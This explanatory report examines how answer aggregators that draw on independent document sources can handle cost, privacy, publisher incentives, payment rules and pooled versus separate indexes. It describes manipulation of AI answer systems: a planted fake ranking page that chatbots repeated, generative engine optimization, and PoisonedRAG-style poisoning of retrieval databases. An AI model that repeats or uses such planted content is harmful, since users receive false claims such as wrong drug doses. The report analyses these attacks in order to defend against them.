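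The experiments put two documents in each prompt, so each question would update at most two sources, which would cost 3.5 cents. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would spend about $35 a day on these updates. The estimate assumes a network fee of 0.09 gwei per unit of computation (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). At 1 gwei, the same updates would cost nearly $390 a day.

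Privacy may be a greater concern than price. The update includes the question, and a public blockchain keeps it permanently. Clinicians' questions could contain details that identify a patient. A safer design would keep the text of each question in private storage and publish only a hash of it, with random data added so that nobody could find the question by guessing.

Some aggregators may not need a blockchain. *TrustChain-RAG* (Dzialo, 2026) describes a system that records a single organisation's document changes, searches and answers on a private blockchain. The blockchain has three nodes, run by the IT, security and compliance departments. Dzialo admits that the distributed trust is "theatrical" if one person controls all three.

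The blockchain added about 120 milliseconds per question, and removing it did not affect answer accuracy or access control. Dzialo considers a signed, append-only log simpler, and sufficient for an organisation that isn't worried about insiders altering records. An aggregator and its sources could use a similar log, with each source keeping its own copy of the latest root. If the aggregator later changed an old score, the log's root would no longer match the sources' copies.

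None of these methods can be used to verify that a document is true. F could pass every check and still return a passage that wrongly gives 40 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol.

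## Giving sources a reason to be accurate

An operator can run every search as declared and still have little reason to check its documents. In the clinicians' example, hospital pharmacy A checks doses because its own patients depend on them. The retailer behind E may sell more if its portal leaves out warnings, and F's operator wants people to believe false doses. An aggregator has to change what operators like these gain and lose in order to influence them.

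### What operators gain and lose

For most websites, good content used to attract visitors, who brought in money through advertising, subscriptions or sales. AI answers reduce these visits. Conroy cites a Pew Research Center study of Google users in *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post for the network company Cloudflare. When Google showed an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time and a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time, according to PPC Land, which adds that Google called the study's methodology flawed.

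A citation can be valuable even if nobody clicks it, because it puts a company's name or a political claim in front of the reader. An operator who wants influence therefore loses little when traffic falls, but a publisher that pays for fact-checking with advertising may lose much of its income.

Operators can also withhold their content. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that, from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would block AI training crawlers on pages with advertisements unless the site's owner chose otherwise. That rule concerns training, but operators can also refuse crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions.

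A flat fee can drive out the most careful sources first. Suppose an aggregator pays every source 3 cents per passage. Source A pays a pharmacist 5 cents to check each passage, and source F spends nothing on checking. A loses 2 cents on each passage and has a reason to leave, while F makes a profit and would probably supply its passages for free. Raising the fee to 6 cents keeps A but also doubles F's income. In 1970, Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough for one, so the owners of good cars don't sell. The aggregator avoids this only if accurate passages earn more than false ones.

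### What AI companies pay for

The largest payments come from direct contracts between AI companies and publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) puts OpenAI's reported agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year deal on 30 November 2026.

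Estimates of the number of deals between publishers and AI companies vary. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 since 2023 in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report from July 2026. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a tracker that lists 99, and says that fewer deals now involve training. Pachal thinks the big agreements are slowing down (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, 2026). Weiss and colleagues doubt that licensing will fully replace the income publishers have lost.

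Smaller sites can charge crawlers through Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which lets each site set a price of at least $0.001 per page fetched. At the minimum price, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced custom pricing and a way for crawlers to find participating sites, but the guide that Rijo summarises still described the service as a closed beta in November 2026. A crawler that stores a page pays for it only once, even if the copy is used in many answers.

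Several companies are now trying to pay for use instead:

| Scheme | What the publisher earns money for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare with Ceramic.ai | Appearing in Ceramic's search results | Experiment, no published prices |
| Cloudflare with You.com | Each piece of premium content that an AI agent buys | Experiment, no published prices |
| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | "Delivered value" when AI products use the content | Pilot |
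| Google's AI contribution pilot | Content that contributed "significantly" to an AI answer | Pilot, no published formula |
| Internet Licensing Collective | A share of a blanket fee, based on how the licensee used the content | Yahoo is the first licensee |

Conroy explains that Cloudflare is experimenting because an AI company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises publishers usage reports and lets them set their own terms. In *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, Davies and Guaglione (2026) found that publishers in Google's pilot see a monthly payment on their dashboard but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

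The Internet Licensing Collective negotiates for many publishers together. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays it a fee tied to revenue and uses the content in its AI search engine, Scout. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes rules that base payouts on how much content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when its page is used to check a fact than when it is used in other ways. The lower payment may fairly reflect how much text the reader sees, but it gives publishers little reason to produce material for fact-checking.

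None of these published rules ties payment to accuracy. Google comes closest. In a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, it says it is testing partnerships with websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers. But a false passage can also contribute significantly to an answer, and Google hasn't published a formula that would distinguish false passages from accurate ones. Direct deals may contain accuracy clauses, but most of the contracts are confidential.

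The leading licensing standard doesn't cover accuracy either. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lets a site publish licensing terms that crawlers can read. It has eight payment types, including payment per crawl and payment each time content contributes to an AI answer. The licensor can also give five warranties, which cover ownership, authority to license, copyright infringement, consent for personal data, and malware. None covers whether the content is true, and a standard disclaimer lets the licensor provide the content "as is". The standard allows extensions, so someone could add an accuracy warranty, but software that doesn't recognise an extension must ignore it.

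Few publishers seem to use the standard so far. IPTC's *RSL — License*, a monitoring page from a news standards body, found that two out of 502 publishers linked to an RSL licence in their crawler instructions. Digiday points out that such standards work only if AI companies choose to honour them.

### Steering answers for gain

In February 2026 a BBC reporter published a page on a personal website that ranked the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. The page put the reporter first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. According to BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claims within 24 hours. Futurism adds that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. Some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, so the reporter added to the page that it was "not satire", which seemed to work.

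The subject was a data void, so the test doesn't show how often the trick works on topics that reliable sources cover. A search consultant told the BBC that companies already use a commercial version of it. In the consultant's example, a shoe brand that publishes a list of the year's best waterproof shoes and puts itself first is likely to appear in answers from Google and ChatGPT.

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is the practice of rewriting content so that AI answer systems cite it more often. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2024) and reported that rewriting could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%, with visibility measured by the length and position of the text that cited the page. Adding statistics and quotations was among the better techniques. These edits help the reader if the statistics are real, but they can also make an unsupported page look well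 researched.

Gains measured on one publisher don't show what happens when every publisher adapts. In the repeated simulations described below, publishers had almost nothing to gain from rewriting under the three conventional defences. Rewriting changed their exposure by at most about 4% in either direction, even before the defence took effect. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the published scores.

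Payment schemes may make GEO easier. Publishers in Cloudflare's experiment with Ceramic will see the top queries that led to their pages, the snippets shown and their average position. A good publisher could use this data to find questions it answers badly, but F's operator could use it to choose where to place the next false dose.

### Why penalties alone stall

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, study GEO as a repeated game between a publisher and an aggregator, which they call the platform. Each round has three steps:

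1. The publisher sees the aggregator's last defence and rewrites its pages to get more citations.
2. The aggregator compares the old and new versions and infers which rewriting rules the publisher follows.
3. The aggregator adjusts how it treats pages that follow those rules.

In one simulation on shopping questions, the aggregator warned the language model about suspected GEO, which is a common defence. Over five rounds, the pages accumulated invented details, and both the rewrites and the answers became worse than they would have been without GEO.

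Part of the problem is that useful edits and manipulative ones often look alike. Clear headings and prominent figures help readers, and they also attract citations. In the paper's simplified model, the best strength for the penalty is:

strength = (B − C × ρ) / K, or zero if this is negative

B measures how much the penalty reduces the exposure of manipulated pages, and C measures the harm from penalising good pages by mistake. ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its use of citation-seeking techniques, and K, which is positive, reflects how quickly the penalty's side effects grow. With invented values of B = 0.3, C = 0.5 and K = 1, the best penalty strength is 0.2 when ρ is 0.2. It falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.6, because any penalty would then do as much harm as good.

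The penalty can make invented details less rewarding, but it also gives the publisher no new reason to add useful facts. Eventually the publisher runs out of edits that benefit it, the aggregator has little left that it can safely penalise, and further rounds of edits and penalties don't improve anything for readers.

### A reward for checkable claims

Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for facts that the aggregator can check against the page's earlier version. In their method, called VCR, the aggregator calculates:

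suspicion = (match with known GEO rules) × (size of the edit)

credit = λ × min(cap, c × n)

final score = suspicion − credit

Here n is the number of factual claims that the original supports and the rewrite makes more prominent, c is the credit per claim, and λ is the strength of the reward. The aggregator puts pages with low scores earlier in the prompt. In the paper's example, a page about earbuds gets credit for highlighting an 8-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each bud, but not for adding "industry-leading".

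In an invented example, the match is 0.8 and the edit size is 0.5, which gives a suspicion of 0.4. If λ = 1, c = 0.1 and the cap is 0.3, three supported facts lower the final score to 0.1. A fourth would not lower it further because of the cap.

The researchers compared VCR with a warning in the prompt, with removing suspicious pages ("hard reject"), and with deleting typical GEO phrases. They used three sets of questions and three language models. These are the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percentage points:

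| Defence | Manipulated exposure removed | Change in publisher's exposure from the original | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Hard reject | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Phrase deletion | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

The net score is the sum of the other two columns. VCR had the highest net score in all nine combinations, beating the best rival by an average of 12.1 points. Its lead ranged from 2.2 points with GPT-4o-mini to 24.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

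But the net score is a poor measure of defence. Suppose rewriting raises a publisher's exposure from 100 to 120. A defence that does nothing removes 0% and leaves the publisher 20% above its original level, for a score of 20. A defence that brings exposure back to exactly 100 removes 16.7% and leaves a change of zero, for a score of only 16.7. By definition, the score is also positive whenever rewriting would have raised exposure without a defence. VCR therefore leads mostly because publishers responded to it with rewrites that the models were more likely to cite.

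This could still be good for readers if the rewrites were better. On the shopping questions, a language model gave VCR's rewritten pages an average quality of 0.760 out of 1, compared with 0.741 for the best rival, and a factuality score of 0.820, compared with 0.788. The quality of the final answers barely differed, at 0.520 and 0.515. These differences are much smaller than you would expect from the 12.1 points.

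The publishers themselves gained almost nothing. In eight of the nine combinations, their exposure ended 1.2 to 4.8 points lower than before any rewriting. Xu and colleagues treat anything within 5 points as no change, but a real publisher might want a gain in return for the effort of rewriting.

The method withstands some obvious attacks. When the researchers told the publisher the rule and let it optimise against that rule, the net score fell but stayed well above the warning's. Without the penalty, the publisher exploited the reward and the net score turned negative.

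The standard of evidence is the weak point, because the aggregator checks each claim only against the publisher's own earlier text. If a line near the bottom of F's old page wrongly gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 40 grams, F can move the figure to the top and earn credit for a supported claim. An attacker could also publish plain false pages first and improve them later.

If a source earns credit only when its earlier page supports its current one, it earns none for corrections. When a medicines register replaces an outdated dose, the old page doesn't support the new figure, so the correction may even look suspicious. New pages also earn nothing, because they have no earlier version.

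Checking claims against other pages would avoid this, but attackers can create those pages too. Xu and colleagues found that when an attacker created a separate page to support invented claims, and the aggregator checked against that page, many of the claims went undetected. The aggregator would need evidence from somewhere the publisher can't write to. For drug doses, it could keep a set of independently checked answers and credit only claims that agree with them, though this would cover only a small share of questions.

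### Dividing credit among publishers

When there are several publishers, how an aggregator divides citations among them also affects what they write. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models each document as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The answer is also a point, usually a mix of the retrieved documents and the language model's own knowledge. A publisher gains from being close to the answer and loses by moving away from what it originally wanted to say.

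One rule gives all the credit to the source closest to the answer. A simplified example shows why this can go on forever. Two publishers start equally far from a fixed answer, the credit is worth 100, and each step towards the answer costs 10:

- If neither moves, they share the credit and get 50 each.
- The first publisher takes one step, wins all the credit and keeps 90.
- The second takes two steps and keeps 80, so the first takes three, and so on.
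- When the leader is nine steps in, overtaking would cost the other publisher everything it could win, so it returns to its original text.
- The leader no longer needs nine steps and goes back to one, and the race starts again.

No pair of positions is stable, because one publisher can always do better by moving. Dekel and colleagues prove that some games with this rule have no equilibrium. In their simulations, with five publishers and up to 1,000 rounds, the rule rarely led to a stable outcome.

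A linear rule divides the credit in proportion to relative closeness:

credit = 1/n + m × (average distance of the others − own distance)

Here n is the number of publishers, and m is between 0 and 1/n. A publisher that is slightly closer now gets slightly more credit instead of all of it, so small edits never cause a sudden jump in credit. The researchers prove that under this rule, publishers who keep making worthwhile improvements will eventually stop making changes, provided the aggregator writes its answer from every publisher's document.

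Most retrieval systems use only the top few passages rather than every document, so a small edit can still push a document into or out of the prompt, and the proof no longer applies. A federation of six hospitals could use a passage from each member every time, but a web search engine couldn't. A third rule, *softmax*, divides credit smoothly on an exponential scale. It has no such proof, but it always settled in the simulations that used every document.

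Stability isn't necessarily good for users. When the model's own knowledge contributed to the answers, crediting only the closest source gave more relevant answers and citations than either smooth rule, because competition forced publishers to bring their content closer to what users asked. The smooth rules were better for publishers, who didn't have to change their content as much. The best rule therefore depends on how much weight the aggregator gives to users and publishers.

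"Relevant" here means close in meaning, and the model has no variable for truth, so a publisher whose false claim matches a false answer would get full credit under the first rule. To avoid this, an aggregator would have to apply the rule only to sources or claims that had passed some other check.

### Paying for honest reports when nobody knows the answer

An aggregator can't pay for correct answers if it doesn't know which ones are correct. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed *peer prediction*, which pays each participant according to how well their report predicts another participant's.

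Suppose the question is whether the maximum dose of a drug changed this year, and in half of such cases it did. Any source that checks its records gets the right answer 80% of the time. If one source finds "yes", the chance that another also finds "yes" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first source finds "no", the chance that the other finds "yes" is 32%.

The aggregator turns each report into one of these predictions and pays 1 dollar minus the square of the prediction's error. If a source reports "yes" and its peer agrees, it earns 1 − 0.32² = 90 cents. If the peer disagrees, it earns 1 − 0.68² = 54 cents. These are the average payments for a source whose peer checks and reports honestly:

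| What the source does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 78 cents |
| Doesn't check, and guesses | 72 cents |
| Checks and reports the opposite | 65 cents |

A source earns the most by reporting honestly, even though the aggregator never learns the correct answer. But checking earns only 6.5 cents more than guessing. If a check costs the source a dollar, the aggregator has to multiply all the payments by more than 15 to make checking worthwhile, which raises the payment for an honest report to about $12. The aggregator could recover some of that money by charging sources a fixed entry fee.

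The sources can do even better by agreeing to say "yes" every time. They would always match and earn 90 cents each without checking anything. The main objection to peer prediction is that an uninformative agreement like this is stable, just as honest reporting is, and can pay more.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reduce this problem by using several questions. In a simple version, a source gains 1 point if it agrees with a peer on the same question, and loses 1 point if its answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. Honest sources in the example agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across questions, so they score 0.18 points on average. Sources that always say "yes" gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score zero.

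The sources could still coordinate on something easier to find than the truth, such as whatever a certain website says. Their answers would vary from question to question but always match each other, so they would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than honest sources earn. Sources that copy from one another or from a shared supplier would earn the same amount without agreeing to coordinate.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, asks each participant for two things: their own answer, and the share of others they expect to give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted:

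answer score = log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so if everyone else is honest, a participant's true opinion is the one most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a regulator has recently lowered the maximum dose of a drug. Of 100 sources, 60 still give the old dose and 40 give the new one. The operators of the 60 don't know about the change and expect 95% of the other sources to agree with theirs. The operators of the 40 know that many sources haven't been updated, and expect 70% of the others to give the old dose.

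| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dose | 60% | 84% | −0.49 |
| New dose | 40% | 10% | 1.97 |

The method selects the new dose even though most sources give the old one. A majority vote would have got this wrong, so the method could help keep correct updates that filtering methods tend to discard.

Prelec's method would be hard to use with the clinicians' six sources, because his proof requires many participants and ordinary search services return passages without predicting what others will say. The method would also reward some attacks. If F's operator set up 30 sites that gave the same false dose, that dose would be far more common than anyone else predicted and would get a high score.

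Neither payment rule can make a source more accurate than its documents. The operator of D, the outdated handbook, could report its contents honestly and still be wrong. But the rules can make it worthwhile for the operator to look for updates, if the payment exceeds the cost of looking.

### Paying by contribution

The Shapley value, which Lu and colleagues use to score sentences, can also divide a payment among sources. The aggregator calculates how much each source adds to the value of the answer when it joins, averaged over every order in which the sources could join. For six sources, it needs the value of 2⁶ = 64 combinations. For 20, it needs more than a million, so in practice it would have to use a sample.

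Suppose a correct answer is worth 12 cents, and A and B each hold the complete answer. Whichever joins first adds 12 cents and the other adds nothing, so each earns 6 cents when averaged over the two possible orders. If B's operator registers a second source with the same documents, each of the three sources is first in a third of the orders and earns 4 cents. The operator then collects 8 cents instead of 6 without supplying anything new, and would collect 10.8 cents if it ran nine such sources.

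Splitting doesn't always pay. Here A and B start with 6 cents each in both situations:

| Situation | What B's operator does | B's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each hold the whole answer | Registers an identical second source | 8 cents |
| The answer needs one fact from A and one from B | Registers an identical second source | 4 cents |
| The answer needs one fact from A and one from B | Splits its fact into two parts, both of them necessary | 8 cents |

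In the second row, B's two sources can replace each other, so A becomes the only indispensable source. An operator who knows which kind of question is common can divide its collection accordingly. The aggregator can prevent this by calculating one payment per verified owner, but this fails if the owner uses several companies to hide its ownership.

Copying distorts the payments in the same way as splitting. If E copies B's page, E takes part of the payment for B's work. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) suggests reducing each dataset's payment if it is similar to others, so that copies bring no extra income. For factual questions, two hospitals that independently confirmed a dose would also look similar and earn less, even though an aggregator needs independent confirmation when it suspects that someone is lying.

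The aggregator can measure how much each source changed the answer without knowing the correct one, as with Lu and colleagues' scores. But if it paid sources by that measure, it would pay F the most when the answer gave F's false dose.

### When a lie pays

A source that expects to earn money for years has something to lose if the aggregator catches it lying. Whether this is enough to keep it honest depends on the source's profit, how much it values future earnings, and the chance of getting caught.

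Suppose a source earns a profit of 1 per period. Its discount factor is 0.99, which means that it values income from the next period at 99% of the same income now. All future profit is then worth:

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

If the aggregator has a 5% chance of catching a lie and ends the relationship when it does, the expected loss from lying once is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. One lie is profitable if it brings in more than that, or about five periods' profit. The same threshold applies to a source that lies in every period. It would earn 1 + g per period, where g is the gain from each lie, and have a 95% chance of keeping the relationship after each period. Its expected total is (1 + g) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), which exceeds the honest total of 100 when g is more than 4.95.

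The table gives the threshold for other values:

| Chance of catching the lie | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 1.98 | 19.98 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 4.95 | 49.95 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 49.5 | 499.5 |

An operator that plans to close or sell its source soon has a low discount factor, so its good record offers little protection. An intruder who takes over a source cares even less about its future income. The publisher of the fake Postmark package may have built trust only to use it once.

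Current prices for content are also low compared with what a source can earn by lying. A site that gets 1,000 paid fetches a day at Cloudflare's minimum price makes at most $1 a day. Even with a daily discount factor of 0.9999, its future income is worth about $10,000, so a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $500. A clinic could make more than that from one patient who chose it because of a misleading answer. Paying accurate sources more would make lying less attractive, but probably not enough to deter it on topics where a lie is worth thousands of dollars.

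### Deposits and exclusion

An aggregator can ask each operator for a deposit and keep it if it catches the operator lying. With a deposit of D, one lie pays only if it brings in more than:

(chance of catching it) × (99 + D)

If a lie is worth 50 and the chance of detection is 5%, the deposit must be at least 901, or 901 periods' profit, to deter it. If the aggregator raises that chance to 50%, a deposit of 1 is enough. Spending on better detection may therefore achieve more than requiring a larger deposit, and it is easier on small operators such as a patients' charity, which can't lock up several years' income.

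Large deposits also make false accusations expensive for honest sources. If the aggregator wrongly punishes an honest source in 1% of periods, a source with a deposit of 901 loses an average of about 9 per period, nine times its profit. An honest operator would stay away unless the rate of false accusations was below about 0.1%. An operator that profits from lying can afford the risk, so a careless deposit scheme could drive out honest sources, as a flat fee does.

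An operator should lose its deposit only for something the aggregator can prove, such as returning search results that don't match its published index. An incorrect passage doesn't prove dishonesty, because even A is wrong on 5% of the questions it answers. But this rule doesn't cover the case that matters most to clinicians, in which F searches its index correctly, returns the false dose in its documents and keeps its deposit.

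The aggregator can still exclude a source for falling reliability scores without proving intent. How well this deters lying depends on how easily the operator can return under another name. In the trial described earlier, a good new source could qualify in four days. If an excluded operator can register again and pass the same trial, it loses about four days' profit instead of 99. With a daily profit of 1 and a 5% chance of detection, a lie is then profitable if it earns more than about 0.2. The aggregator would need verified identities, a registration fee or a much longer trial to make exclusion costly.

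An aggregator that excludes a source also loses that source's correct answers. E has the widest coverage of the clinicians' assistant's sources, but its incentive to mislead is strongest for products that the retailer sells. The aggregator could exclude E only from questions about those products, if it can find out what the retailer sells.

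## Deciding whether to pool the data or leave it with its owners

An aggregator needs audits, copying tests and reliability votes largely because it can't open the sources' files. Pooling the documents in a single index would let one administrator inspect and clean them, but everyone would then depend on that administrator. The two arrangements differ in these ways:

| | One pooled index | Separate sources |
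|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One search covers every document | Depends on which sources the aggregator asks and how it merges their results |
| Integrity | The administrator can clean everything, but one mistake or break-in can affect every answer | Most failures stay within one source, but attackers have more ways in and nobody sees the whole |
| Privacy | The administrator holds every document and sees every question | Owners keep their documents, but more parties see the questions |
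| Freshness | Copies are as old as the last update | Corrections take effect at once |
| Cost | Mostly in building and updating the index | Mostly in answering each question |
| Power over ranking | The administrator ranks everything | Operators choose what to return, and the aggregator puts it in order |

### The accuracy lost by dividing a collection

Dividing a collection doesn't have to make retrieval worse. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, prove this for a system that scores each passage separately and keeps the best K. A passage among the best K overall is also among the best K in its own part, because at most K − 1 passages in the whole collection rank ahead of it. If every part returns its best K, sorting the results by score and keeping the top K gives the same list as a single index.

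Each source must return enough passages. Suppose the prompt has room for eight, and one of four sources holds the best eight. The aggregator finds all of them if each source returns eight, but only two if each returns two. The proof also requires exact search, the same scoring method at every source and no document in more than one source. Independent operators may break any of these conditions, and they may also withhold passages.

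Peng and colleagues simulated ten sites that all ran the same embedding model and all answered every question. They therefore report identical accuracy for a pooled index and for a search of all ten sites. They also tested a more private method, in which sites send vectors instead of text and a small trained model converts the vectors into a form the language model can use. These are the percentages of correct answers when the sites specialised in different topics:

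| Questions | No retrieval | Worst single site | Text, pooled or from all sites | Vectors, pooled | Vectors from all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (medical images) | 49.6 | 46.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 83.2 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 54.0 | 14.4 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| KILT-NQ (Google searches) | 17.7 | 19.4 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 21.9 |

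On three of the four sets, a user who could search only the worst site would do worse than with no retrieval. Sending vectors instead of text usually lowered accuracy far more than dividing the documents did. On PubMedQA, sending vectors lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points whether or not the documents were in one pool.

Accuracy also falls when some sites don't respond. With vectors, accuracy on SLAKE dropped from 63.7% when all ten sites responded to 55.3% when only one randomly chosen site responded to each question.

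Addison, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *C-FedRAG*, compared a pool of four medical collections with two simulated sites that held two collections each. Llama 3 8B answered 500 questions from PubMedQA and 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ, another biomedical set:

| Retrieval | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| Pooled index | 67.2 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Two sites, merged by vector similarity | 61.6 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
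| Two sites, merged by a reranker | 65.4 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| PubMed alone | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.7 |
| Wikipedia alone | 42.6 | 67.2 | 54.9 |
| StatPearls alone | 41.6 | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| Textbooks alone | 36.4 | 55.7 | 46.0 |

The separate sites seem to score higher than the pooled index once they have a reranker, but the pooled index was tested without one. The gaps between the averages could also be chance, since each score has a standard error of about two points. The choice of collection mattered much more than whether the collections were pooled. PubMed alone did almost as well as the whole pool, while each of the other three made the model less accurate on average than it was without retrieval.

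Some questions need facts from several owners. For example, one source might list a medicine's ingredients and another the interactions of each ingredient. *FedV-KGQA in Practice* (2026) tested such questions on a database of linked facts, split among three owners. Each question earned 1 point if the correct answer ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The system that combined the three parts scored 0.76, 0.65 and 0.54 on three sets of questions, only 0.03 to 0.04 below a pooled database. The best single part scored 0.40, 0.20 and 0.32. The system combined learned representations of people, places and things, so an aggregator that receives only passages might fall further below a pooled database.

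A single owner can also divide a collection by topic, so that each search needs to cover only part of it. *MICO* (2022) grouped documents this way and searched only the ten most promising groups, 15.6% of the total, but still covered almost 95% of the documents that a full search returned. Independent collections are divided by owner instead of topic, so an aggregator would usually have to search a larger share of them.

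Peer-to-peer systems, which have no central index, can also be nearly as accurate as a system that pools the data. *Distributed Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to that of a pooled system on academic, medical and news questions. In Neague and colleagues' system, 99% of searches found the best supporting document after contacting at most 13 peers. That result assumes the peers are honest.

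### A test with unreliable sources

Lu and colleagues used their six simulated sources and two small Llama models to compare the two arrangements when many of the documents were wrong. The questions came from Natural Questions. Sources A to F had 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their content corrupted, in two versions:

- **Same documents:** Every source held the same Wikipedia documents, and the researchers replaced the given share of the words in the correct answers with random words.
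- **Different documents:** The researchers divided 3,197 correct documents among the sources and added corrupted ones so that all the sources were the same size. A held 1,066 correct documents, a third of the total, and F held none.

For each question, the system with separate sources chose five of the six, fetched three documents from each and put the best two in the prompt. Its running reliability scores had a weight of 0.5 in the ranking in the first version and 0.2 in the second. The pooled system searched the same corrupted documents without reliability scores. Another pooled system, meant as an upper bound, had only clean documents.

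The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The results for separate sources were measured after 500 warm-up questions, which let the scores stabilize.

| Model | Sources hold | Pooled, corrupted | Separate, Shapley scoring | Separate, evaluator scoring | Pooled, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Same documents | 30.56 | 42.69 | 49.90 | 44.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different documents | 28.74 | 30.60 | 29.90 | 44.24 |
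| Llama 3.1 8B | Same documents | 37.37 | 46.58 | 43.30 | 49.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Different documents | 34.38 | 37.37 | 37.24 | 49.03 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 10.7%. When the sources hold the same documents, Shapley scoring improves results by 12.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger one, and the average of these two gains matches the abstract's figure.

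Independent operators usually hold different documents, and in that setting the gains were only 1.2 to 3.0 points. Shapley scoring recovered only 12% to 20% of the accuracy lost to corruption there, compared with 79% to 89% when the sources held the same documents. Trusting a source more doesn't help if it doesn't have the answer. Lu and colleagues suggest training a classifier to decide for each question whether reliability should affect the ranking.

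With evaluator scoring, the smaller model answered 49.90% of questions correctly from corrupted sources, 5.7 points more than from the clean pool. This is hard to explain, but the two figures may cover different questions, since only the separate sources had a warm-up period. Either way, the clean pool isn't an upper bound on accuracy.

The gains probably come from the scoring, not from leaving the documents with their owners. Before the scores diverged, the separate sources did about as well as the corrupted pool. When the system queried only one source per question, it did worse than the pool.

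The administrator of a pool could also label each document with its source and apply the same scores. A fair comparison would therefore test pooled and separate sources, each with and without scoring. Lu and colleagues tested a pool without scoring and separate sources with it, so their results don't separate the effect of pooling from the effect of scoring. A pool with scoring might do even better than separate sources, because the administrator could also delete individual bad documents from a good source.

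The corruption was also random, so a source's average reliability was a fair guide to the reliability of any of its documents. Colluding sources, or an intruder who changed only the page on one drug, would be much harder to catch, whether the data was pooled or left with its owners.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which both arrangements were given the same scoring and then attacked. Evaluation is scarce in this field, and Chakraborty and colleagues classify only one study as mainly contributing evaluation or analysis.

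### Attacks and leaks

Even a large pool can be easy to poison. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which added five false texts per target question to a database of millions and succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. The database's size offers little protection because the model reads only the top few passages. *Architecture Matters* (2026) lists several ways to get such a text into a pool, including editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared repository and compromising a data supplier.

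When sources are kept separate, counting only one answer per operator limits the damage any one operator can do. The same limit works in a pool only if there are accurate records of who supplied each document.

Break-ins involve a similar trade-off. Suppose every organisation has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year. A pool of six collections has a 2% chance of exposing all six. With six separate sources, there is an 11% chance that at least one suffers a break-in, but usually only one collection leaks. The expected number of exposed collections is 0.12 a year in both cases. Pooling is safer if the administrator has much better security than the owners, but a single break-in would still expose all six collections.

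Attacks are probably easier to detect when the data is pooled. In their survey, Palanisamy and colleagues rate a centralised system's ability to detect attacks as high and a federated system's as medium to low, though these ratings are judgments, not measurements. They expect attacks on a pool to affect the whole system, and attacks on a federation to work gradually and be hard to trace.

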